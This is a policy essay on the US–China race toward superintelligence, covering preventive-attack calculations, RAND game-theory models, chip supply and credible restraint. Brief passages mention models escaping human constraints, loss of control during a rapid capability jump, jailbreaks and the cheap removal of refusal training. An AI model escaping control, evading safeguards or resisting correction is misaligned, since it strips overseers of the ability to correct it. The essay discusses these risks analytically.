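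*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless work. But it also gives the Cuban missile crisis as a reason not to be too confident that rivals would hold back. In October 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. That is far above the 4 per cent that rules out an attack in the earlier example. However, Kennedy chose a naval blockade over bombing the missile sites, and ended the crisis with a deal.

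Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three hold.

The first two steps alone imply a 42 per cent chance of attacks causing a six-month delay, which seems high. China would have to attack a well-prepared programme several times, or do much more damage than hackers usually do, and each new attack would increase the risk of war. If the chance at the second step were 30 per cent instead of 60, the final figure would be about 13 per cent. The estimate is Delaney's own judgement. He thinks China would probably see the danger but is less sure that it would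 act, which is where he and Hendrycks disagree.

### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash studied preventive war over AGI for RAND. Clark (2025) quotes their four main variables in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. The variables are how large and fast the expected shift in power is, how well different kinds of attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

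The first three correspond fairly closely to the terms of the simple test. The fourth applies when leaders expect to fight the rival eventually, or to face extreme demands once it is stronger. They are then choosing between war now and war or surrender later, so they lose less by attacking than it seems. A crisis over Taiwan could lead both governments to think this way, even without any news about AI.

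Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage, rapid change and a lasting benefit to whoever gets it first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that falls behind has time to recover. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, also argues that leaders' beliefs matter. A government that thinks its rival will soon be able to launch a disarming first strike may attack, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

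*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios for preventive military action and concludes that the probability of war is low. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from getting one.

The simple test suggests that the leader may have more reason to attack than the follower. A follower attacking a well-defended leader might have a 25 per cent chance of success and a cost of 20, so it would attack only if it put the chance of the leader becoming dominant above 80 per cent. A leader with AGI could use it to find weaknesses in the follower's computers and to defend its own, so its attack might have a 70 per cent chance of success and a cost of 10. The leader also has less to lose, because without its monopoly it would face an equal rather than a dominant rival. With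 that loss put at 40, it would attack if it thought the chance of losing its monopoly was above 36 per cent, and it might think this almost certain.

So the country that wins may be the one that attacks, to keep its monopoly. The "denial capabilities" that Harris and Harris want would amount to a stealthy attack of this kind. At least one American analyst has also urged Washington to consider bombing Chinese data centres if China came close to AGI first. China would have the same reasons to attack American laboratories if it had the monopoly. The United States never attacked to keep its nuclear monopoly, but an AI monopolist might find its targets much easier to locate and hit.

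Even if war is unlikely, governments might still steal from each other's AI programmes and quietly damage them for years. Hendrycks and colleagues could be right that sabotage will be common, while Burdette and Demelash are right that it will rarely lead to open war. In that case, sabotage would slow programmes and lead to tighter security, but it would not by itself keep anyone from reaching superintelligence.

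RAND's advice on defence is almost the opposite of MAIM's. Clark quotes Burdette and Demelash as favouring "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that no single attack can stop the work. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter attacks by making AI systems harder to disrupt. Halving an attack's chance of success, from 50 to 25 per cent, would raise the chance of dominance needed to justify it from 40 to 80 per cent, making the builder much safer. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about how a rival would interpret the construction. Burying a data centre would take years, and a rival that expected its chance of success to halve would have a reason to attack before the work was finished.

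### What officials do in exercises

RAND has also asked people to play out such decisions in an exercise called Two Moonshots, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. Participants advised the American president, and someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion. They first heard that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then they learned that a leading American company believed it had reached AGI and wanted direct help from the government.

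Participants spent much of the discussion on whether to believe any of this. They wanted the government to be able to check technical claims quickly and to judge whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. They often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving the companies access to secret government data.

Their beliefs about AI strongly affected what they recommended. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The key takeaways don't mention military strikes.

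Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran Robot Insurgency, another exercise in the series, in which participants played the Principals Committee, the president's most senior security advisers. They too wanted better technical analysis, along with stronger infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis.

Exercises like these are a good way to learn what officials would ask and which facts they would lack, but a poor way to estimate the chance of war. With only six runs, even if every group had rejected an attack, the chance that the next group would choose one could still be 39 per cent, because at that rate six groups in a row would refuse about one time in twenty. Participants also don't risk losing a city. In Two Moonshots, the organisers had decided in advance what China would do, so the exercise shows how Americans might respond to China but gives very little evidence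 of how China would respond to them.

### The strike on China that Washington rejected

In the early 1960s, American officials had to decide whether to act against China's programme to build its first atomic bomb, an episode that Hendrycks and colleagues mention as a precedent. In July 1963, President Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

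Officials also considered conventional air raids, sabotage by agents inside China, and commando raids from Taiwan. In 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, advised against attacking. He thought a few Chinese bombs would do little to change the balance of power, China was unlikely to use them first, and a raid would at best delay China's bomb programme. The Americans also might not know where all the important sites were.

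On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than make an unprovoked attack alone. They left open the possibility of acting with the Soviet Union, but again Moscow wasn't interested. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

The planner was right to doubt the intelligence. In August, American analysts had thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a raid on the plant they suspected of making plutonium would have left that uranium untouched.

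By the simple test, the decision was easy. The United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads, and China had no prospect of dominating it. Chinese leaders who believed in superintelligence would see a much greater danger in an American AI programme than the United States faced in 1964. But China couldn't have answered an American raid then with nuclear weapons, whereas today either country could answer an attack with them. The episode is therefore better evidence that governments avoid wars with uncertain results than that they would accept being dominated.

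The Soviet Union also considered attacking China's nuclear sites. In August 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. China had tested a hydrogen bomb by then, and the Soviet Union had much more reason to fear China than the United States did, but the Soviets also decided not to attack.

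## How would rivals compete without attacking?

A country that decides not to attack a rival's AI programme can try to outbuild it. The Soviet Union tolerated Chinese nuclear weapons in 1969 partly because it had far more of its own. A country can also accept second place and try to make it tolerable, which is roughly what China seems to be doing.

### Two models of the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a simple model for RAND in which the race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by speeding up no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In a trust dilemma, each side would hold back if it were sure that the other would.

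Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which puts less effort into safety. Exactly one of them reaches AGI first. Four quantities decide what they do:

- A is the value to a country of getting there first.
- B is the value of coming second. It is above zero because the loser can still use AGI.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates, and is less than one half. If both choose the same pace, their chances are equal.
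- c is the harm each country suffers if either accelerates, for example from an AI that nobody controls or from a war.

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. A country should therefore race, whatever its rival does, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, a country that accelerates gains 0.3 × 80, or 24, before counting the harm.

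| Shared harm (c) | Both hold back | Only one accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 each | 74 for the faster country, 26 for the slower | 50 each |
| 30 | 60 each | 54 for the faster country, 6 for the slower | 30 each |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets more by accelerating whether its rival is cautious (74 instead of 60) or fast (50 instead of 26), so both race and end up with 50. In the second row, a country does better by staying cautious if its rival is cautious, and by speeding up if its rival is fast. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, which is the same as a trust dilemma. With these numbers, each government has to be more than 80 per cent sure of the other's restraint before caution is the better choice (24 divided by the harm of 30). If the harm were 100, it would only need to be more than 24 per cent sure.

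The model assumes that both governments see the same risks. If Washington put the harm at 10 and Beijing put it at 30, Washington would accelerate regardless. Beijing would then expect a payoff of 30 from racing and 6 from holding back, so it would join a race it thought reckless. This result assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If Beijing thought its own racing would add more than 24 to the harm, it would hold back even if Washington raced.

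Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again between caution and racing in each round until one of them reaches AGI. Caution is easier to sustain when AGI is far off and slower development pays well in the meantime. If AGI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, a harm of 10 would be enough to keep both countries cautious, as long as caution earned at least 1.6 more per round than racing. At present caution probably earns less than racing, because customers pay for the newest models. A country could also threaten to race permanently if its rival ever raced, but it would have to be able to detect the rival's cheating.

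Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds sabotage to the countries' choices. Root finds that cooperation brings the United States and China the most growth, yet each does best by sabotaging the other. Root also finds that shared catastrophic risks could still create conditions for cooperation.

### Does the prize make the race more dangerous?

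In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument the premises behind a race to superintelligence, which are that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They describe three dangers that a country would have to survive to win. Its rivals might go to war to stop it, it might lose control of its own AI, and the few people in charge of the AI might end democracy at home.

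The second danger follows from the racers' own argument that AI could defeat a superpower's armed forces, because such an AI could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage requires a very rapid jump in ability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and that people are most likely to lose control during such a jump.

The two papers therefore differ mainly in whether they assume that the danger grows with the prize. Abraham and colleagues set the harm independently of A and B, and list this as a limitation of their model. Suppose the gap between winning and losing grows tenfold, from 80 to 800, so that the gain from accelerating rises from 24 to 240. If the harm stays at 30, every country races. If the harm grows in proportion to the prize, in this case to 300, the countries remain in a trust dilemma however large the prize becomes.

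Holding back also means different things in the two papers. In RAND's model, somebody still builds AGI, so a cautious country has an even chance of coming second. For Katzke and Futerman, holding back means no state runs a superintelligence project and every state stays as secure as it is now. They assume governments mainly want to survive and have little wish to dominate. A government that did want to dominate might race anyway.

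Their argument is strong against anyone who believes in the military advantage and expects control to be difficult. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who takes loss of control seriously but thinks a large lead is the best way to prevent it. The variable c measures only the harm that racing adds. If superintelligence would be almost as dangerous when built slowly, an agreement to slow down would achieve little, and governments would need an agreement to stop instead.

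### China's chip problem

China's best-funded crash programme is for chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, described it to a House committee in April as "Manhattan Project-like". *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 per cent of their country's AI chip market in 2025, with Huawei accounting for about half of that. Before 2023, Nvidia held 90 per cent or more of the market.

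Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips this year, and its competitor Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips. A 950PR does low-precision arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100, according to Huawei's published specifications, so 750,000 would equal roughly 375,000 H100s. Smugglers had probably brought more than that into China by the end of 2025; Epoch AI estimates 660,000. Berg and Ho expect the United States to have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027.

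The bottleneck is manufacturing. The best factories print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells and that China can't buy. Chinese factories use older machines and print each layer in several passes, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of those that work. Chan cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Chinese factories aim to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) a year to 100,000 within one to two years. These figures look low for a year and may be monthly, which is how the industry usually counts. If a wafer holds 80 large chips and 40 per cent of them work, 20,000 wafers would yield 640,000 chips, about half of what Huawei and Cambricon plan between them.

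American restrictions caused much of this shortage. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei and helped keep EUV machines out of China. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. But in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, which is better than any chip made in China, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

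Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short run but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the leaders with the help of smuggled chips, data centres abroad, distillation and more efficient models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses fewer than 4 per cent of them for each token. Chinese chipmakers have also gained customers who used to buy from Nvidia. Beijing set out in 2014, before the controls, to lead the world in chips by 2030, but Chan says the controls made this effort much more urgent.

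Chinese writers make a similar argument. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article in a Communist Party journal, Yang (2026) admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and complains that Chinese researchers are better at improving existing methods than at inventing new ones. He expects the blockade to force them to develop their own approach.

How much the controls help the United States monopolise advanced AI depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrives within three years, China will probably still be short of chips. Reuters has reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. If superintelligence takes fifteen years, the controls may have helped to create a Chinese industry that no longer needs American permission.

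Money is another constraint on China, even with the state's help. A national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, and robotics is a main target of a newer $138 billion venture capital fund. But Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone. China's clearest advantage is electricity. The country added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, mostly solar and wind, which on average produce well below their capacity.

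### Giving models away

A company that is behind can hurt the leader's business by giving its product away. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI all let people download their main models. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, says that these models cost far less to use than comparable closed American models, sometimes less than a tenth as much, and that this threatens the profits American companies make by keeping their models closed. Those profits help pay for the next generation of American chips.

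Openness has also won users for Chinese models. They have overtaken American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. State media also treat openness as diplomacy. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) presents the release of Kimi K3 as part of China's contribution to governing AI.

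Whatever the motive for releasing a model's weights, nobody can monopolise an ability that anyone can download. But a company that gives away its best models earns less from them, and so has less to spend on chips. Beijing may also decide that the best models are too valuable or dangerous to share. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report of 7 July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. An end to such releases would be one of the clearer public signs that China's strategy had changed.

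### Rare earths and Taiwan

China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, including those in chipmaking machines. In April 2025, Beijing began to require export licences for seven of them, and a magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago car plant for a week. In October, Beijing announced much broader rules, under which it would review case by case exports for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. Trump and Xi met three weeks later, and each side agreed to suspend its newest restrictions for a year.

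So Beijing can get concessions this way, and it could do the same in response to an American state programme, perhaps demanding access to chips. But the threat encourages other countries to build their own refineries, just as American controls encourage China to build chip factories. The United States could also set aside a stockpile for the programme, which would need far less than the car industry does.

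A more dangerous option for China would be to blockade Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC has begun production in Arizona, but a blockade would still stop most new deliveries to an American programme. The programme would keep the chips it already had, and the United States has several times as many as China. A blockade would also risk war, which a government that had chosen not to attack data centres would presumably want to avoid. It makes little sense as a way of competing in AI, unless China expects the American stock of chips to grow very quickly or wants Taiwan for other reasons.

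### Does Beijing want superintelligence?

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve factories, hospitals, schools, science and the armed forces, and are not aiming for AGI. The government's AI Plus policy of August 2025 promotes the use of AI across the economy, and its 2017 plan had similar aims. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the choice of goals both to the government's priorities and to constraints on the industry. It is hard to tell from outside how much each matters, because a government without enough chips to win a race to AGI has a good reason to say it is pursuing other goals.

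The evidence became more mixed in 2026. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that the new five-year plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, whereas in 2017 the same Chinese term could safely be read as "general-purpose AI". More Chinese scientists also see self-improving AI as a promising route to AGI, although most don't expect AI to improve itself rapidly through software alone.

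Company leaders are bolder. Z.AI (also called Zhipu) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. His impression is that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. But Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and the final goal was superintelligence.

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article on governing AI signed Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect of it and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American expert on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest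 language on the subject to appear in an outlet this authoritative. Some Chinese readers think the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" means a looser "burst" of intelligence.

The warning takes up only a few lines of a long article. Qing Yuan also complains about the gap between rich and poor countries, slow negotiations, one-sided export controls and exclusive clubs of states, and doesn't call for anyone to slow down. Some readers think the article reflects the journal's own view, not a change of policy. It is good evidence that people close to the leadership can now publicly discuss losing control of AI. It does little to show that China is racing to superintelligence, and might be slight evidence against it.

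Other official and semi-official writing also emphasises control. Fan (2026), who works at a research centre under the industry ministry, argues in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* that society needs AGI that people can govern, and doubts that safeguards added from outside will be enough. But believing in the danger doesn't make Chinese officials trust foreigners who warn about it. Thorbecke (2026) says in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

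On balance, Beijing's main aim still seems to be wide use, while its leading companies pursue AGI and the government keeps that option open. RAND's model suggests this could be a sensible policy if China expects to copy advances within months and profit from them in its factories, because coming second then isn't so bad. If B rises from 20 to 80 in the earlier example, accelerating against a cautious rival gains only 6, less than the harm of 10. Even if America is already racing, China would gain only 6 by racing too, and the model leaves out the financial cost of racing.

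An American programme to shut China out would change this calculation. If nobody in China could copy the leading model, and American agents were sabotaging Chinese laboratories, B might fall back to 20 or lower. Racing would then be worth at least 24 to China. The "denial capabilities" that Harris and Harris want could therefore give China a reason to race, which it has so far lacked.

### How Chinese writers see the American effort

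Americans who propose a Manhattan Project for AI usually present it as a defence against China, but Chinese writers tend to see American AI policy as an attempt to dominate. In a March 2026 commentary, Wang describes the American companies' closed models as a way of "winning alone" and contrasts them with China's open ones. Chen (2026), in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, quotes Xi's line that AI development should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. An interviewer for the *People's Daily* (2026), the Party's newspaper, remarked that some developed countries had "floored the accelerator" on superintelligence. The AI scientist Zeng Yi replied that an arms race would do incalculable harm and that it would be better to go a little slower.

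Zhou thinks the American government is tightening its control of AI, and cites the treasury secretary's efforts to get leading companies to put about 5 per cent of their shares into a vehicle chosen by the government. But he also sees a deep contradiction in Washington over who should control the technology, because the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the American armed forces were reportedly using AI to choose targets in Iran.

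The scholar Jiang Yuhao was more dismissive of Trump's order renaming AI "super intelligence", arguing that a new name does not fix the industry's failure to raise productivity outside the technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The political economist Di Dongsheng is also fairly relaxed. In *China's AI Strategy*, he borrows Mao's idea of encircling the cities from the countryside, and considers the Chinese AI industry more resilient than American companies.

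If China's leaders share this scepticism, an American announcement might not alarm them much, but a demonstration could. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI" it would have a clear path to being competitive, at least while American laboratories remained badly guarded. Hiroshima had a similar effect on Stalin, but the Soviet Union could look for more uranium at home, whereas China can't get the EUV machines used to make advanced chips that way. If Beijing suddenly became determined to catch up, it would probably begin by pooling the chips it has, renting more abroad and spying harder.

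### Russia

Speeding up would do Russia almost no good because, in RAND's terms, its chance of being first is close to zero whether or not it accelerates. Its best-known models come from the bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex, sanctions have made chips hard to get since 2022, and many programmers left after the invasion of Ukraine. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but he added that he didn't want anyone to have a monopoly, which is a better guide to Russia's interests.

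Russia can download publicly available Chinese models, and its intelligence services can try to steal or sabotage American ones. It also has around 5,500 nuclear warheads, the largest stock in the world. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If Russia kept that ability, it could remain independent without advanced AI.

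Russia has reacted to such a fear before. In 2002 the United States left a treaty that limited missile defences, and in 2018 Putin unveiled several weapons intended to get past them, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo. An American AI programme might lead Russia to build more weapons of this kind, put more of its missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, or keep more of them ready to fire at short notice. Russia might also rely more on automatic systems that could order retaliation after its leaders were dead. These steps would make a disarming attack harder, but keeping more missiles ready to fire and automating retaliation would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

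A Chinese monopoly would be little better for Russia than an American one, because Russia has a long border with China and depends heavily on trade with it. Russia therefore has an interest in keeping either country from getting far ahead. It could help whichever was behind, although since 2022 it has had little to offer that the United States would trust.

### America's allies

America's partners supply much of what an AI programme needs, which gives them a form of influence that Russia lacks. The judgements in the last column are rough.

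| Supplier | What it provides | How soon a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced AI chips | Within months |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that sits beside the chips | Within months, though the American company Micron makes some |
| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals and machines for chip factories | Within months, as stocks ran out |
| Netherlands | All EUV machines | Over years, or sooner if ASML stopped servicing existing machines |

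None of the suppliers is likely to use this power bluntly, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection, and ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in California. But a threat to delay one shipment could matter to an urgent programme, and the suppliers could ask for a share of the results in return. Washington's export controls also depend on them. If the Netherlands and Japan sold China their best equipment, American rules alone would be much less effective.

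An ally could join the American programme, as Aschenbrenner wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and others to do. It would get some of the benefits and perhaps some influence over decisions. But Congress cut Britain off from atomic secrets in 1946, so a careful ally would want something harder to withdraw than a promise, such as a copy of the model's weights on its own territory. Washington would be reluctant to agree because it would worry about spies.

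Hedging is easier, because European governments and companies can buy American services while keeping Chinese open-weight models as a backup. Zhou says Europe is deliberately doing this to depend less on American suppliers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* says the Trump administration is pressing allies to weaken their AI rules, which gives those allies another reason to want alternatives. But a Chinese model is an odd backup for a NATO member, and China might stop publishing its best models.

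Building an independent system would take far more money than Europe has committed. The European Union has set aside €20 billion for large AI computing centres, much of which would go to Nvidia. The total is less than 4 per cent of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026. Some local projects also depend on American firms. In April 2026 OpenAI paused a data centre project in north-east England that would have housed up to 31,000 chips, blaming energy costs and regulation. Industrial electricity costs about four times as much in Britain as in America. Europe could afford to keep a useful model about a year behind the leaders. That might be enough for hospitals and offices, but it would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence.

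If China were the one approaching a monopoly, America's allies would have an easier choice. Most would probably join an American effort quickly and tighten the controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and South Korea and Japan would have the most reason to do so. A Chinese programme would have no comparable group of partners. Russia could offer it energy and intelligence, but no Russian company can make an advanced AI chip.

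## Could the leading state bargain with its rivals or reassure them?

China and Russia would have much less reason to sabotage an American superintelligence programme if they believed the United States would leave them alone once it succeeded. A president could promise this, but a rising state can't bind itself with promises alone. This commitment problem leads some declining states to attack.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways to make such a promise believable. They define restraint as the United States not threatening other countries' survival, even if its AI made this easy, and call breaking that promise "trampling". They want to protect the United States itself, because a preventive war with China would be terrible even if the Americans won.

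Restraint by the United States would still leave it with a monopoly on advanced AI. But if it used the "denial capabilities" that Harris and Harris want, it would be asking China to trust it while sabotaging Chinese laboratories.

### Why rivals might not believe a promise

A punishment that would hurt the United States today might not hurt it once it had superintelligence. Losing its trade with Europe, for example, would be a disaster now, but might matter little if AI had multiplied US output several times over. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

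Their other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that governments change their minds or lose office. In 1994 Boris Yeltsin's Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Yeltsin may have been sincere, but twenty years later Vladimir Putin's Russia annexed Crimea. Patell and Guest add that power itself may change what leaders want, and no official has held as much power as superintelligence might bring.

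### Paying to be believed

Governments sometimes show that they mean what they say by accepting a loss. Patell and Guest divide these signals into four kinds, according to when the loss occurs and whether the government's later behaviour affects it.

| Signal | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A president publicly promises to respect other countries' sovereignty |
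| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A government mobilises troops in a crisis |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A government maintains a nuclear base in an ally's country |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | A government deposits assets with a third party |

The troops and the base show that a government is willing to fight, but spending money is a much worse way to show that it won't. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 30 to any American government, and an aggressive one would gain another 100 by dominating its rivals afterwards. A restrained government would pay up to 30 to reassure rivals, but an aggressive one would pay up to 130. The aggressive government can therefore match anything the restrained one spends, so rivals can't tell from the spending which kind they face. Instalment costs have the same weakness.

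Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because a government loses less if it keeps its word. In this example, even an aggressive government would hold back if it stood to lose more than 100 by trampling its rivals. Patell and Guest doubt that it would lose that much from a damaged reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it, and other governments can't do much to punish a country that no longer needs them.

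A deposit could give the United States more to lose. It might put a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But the power shift problem applies here too: if superintelligence raised the gain from domination to 1,000, a deposit worth 110 would be far too small. In a footnote, Patell and Guest suggest depositing prized historical artefacts, because AI wouldn't make them more abundant. An American government with superintelligence might also take its property back by force, though it would have to overcome the host and the rival at the same time. Chips abroad would also be easier for spies to reach, a serious drawback for a programme trying to protect its model weights.

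Congress could also make it harder for a president to break the promise, but existing proposals leave gaps. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about any combat operation expected to last more than a week, but an AI attack might be over in hours and involve no soldiers. Patell and Guest also point out that new rules for AI weapons could alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that such weapons were on the way.

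A Chinese government with the lead would find most of this harder, because it has no independent legislature or press to hold it to a promise. China has said since 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, but many American officials and analysts doubt this pledge. Xi Jinping has been in power since 2012 and faces no term limit as president, so China's policy may be steadier from year to year. However, foreigners would be relying largely on one man's intentions.

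### Removing the option

A foreclosure guarantee would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to trample anyone, even if a later president wanted to. Its AI systems might be unable to design superweapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or they might refuse to do so even on the government's orders. Patell and Guest also consider "active shields", the engineer Eric Drexler's idea for weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Another of their proposals would make important American assets lock or destroy themselves if the United States struck first.

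Rivals would have no reason to fear being trampled if they were certain that such a guarantee worked, but nobody can build a reliable one yet. Users often get AI models to do things the developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The United States would therefore have to show both that the model was safe when inspectors tested it and that nobody had changed it since.

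A model that refused to design weapons could still make discoveries in physics or biology that people used to make weapons. It might also help build a successor that lacked this guarantee. Patell and Guest suggest that each model could refuse to help build any such successor, but they warn that this would make mistakes harder to correct. If the first model had a bad goal, its developers might be unable to remove that goal from later models.

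A more modest step is for a developer to write respect for sovereignty into its model specification, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The developer could do this soon, but could also quickly reverse the change.

If a foreclosure guarantee worked, the United States would be the only country at the frontier of AI but would not have a decisive strategic advantage. That might suit someone who wanted a monopoly to gain time for safety work, but not someone who wanted one to dominate China.

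### How much reassurance is enough?

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States alone will obtain overwhelming power. Making it credible is easier if rivals doubt that such power is possible, that the United States will soon have it, or that it would use that power to dominate others.

The test from the discussion of preventive attacks shows how much these doubts help. Under its first set of assumptions, an attack was worthwhile if the chance of being dominated was above 40 per cent. Suppose Beijing sees an 80 per cent chance that dominance is possible, the same chance that the United States would then achieve it, and the same chance that Washington would then use it against China. The combined chance is 51 per cent, so an attack is worthwhile. If American reassurances reduce the last figure to 60 per cent, the combined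 chance falls to 38 per cent and an attack is no longer worthwhile.

If Beijing were certain that the United States would achieve dominance, the same reassurances would leave the risk at 60 per cent, and Washington would have to get the chance of hostile use below 40 per cent to deter an attack. If China put its loss from domination at 300 instead of 100, an attack would be worthwhile once the risk exceeded 13 per cent. Washington would then have to reduce the chance of hostile use to about 20 per cent, even if Beijing kept its original doubts about US dominance.

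These figures rest on the assumption that China loses nothing unless the United States uses its power. Chinese leaders would probably disagree, since a country that survives only because another allows it has already lost much of its independence. But a rival that expects to catch up in three years needs to trust the promise for only that long. Reassurance is therefore easiest when the monopoly looks uncertain or temporary.

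### Sharing the benefits

Aschenbrenner would offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects. This resembles the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Nearly every country joined, but those with the strongest reasons to want the weapon were the hardest to persuade. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built bombs, and North Korea joined but later left.

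If the leading state shares the benefits of advanced AI, second place becomes more valuable and rivals have less reason to race. The offer is less reassuring if the leader can later withdraw those benefits. If China could use an American model only through servers in the United States, Washington could cut off access in a dispute. Chinese officials have already seen a similar cutoff, when OpenAI blocked access to its developer service from China in July 2024. While it had access, China could train its own models on the American model's answers, which gives Washington a reason not to offer its best model.

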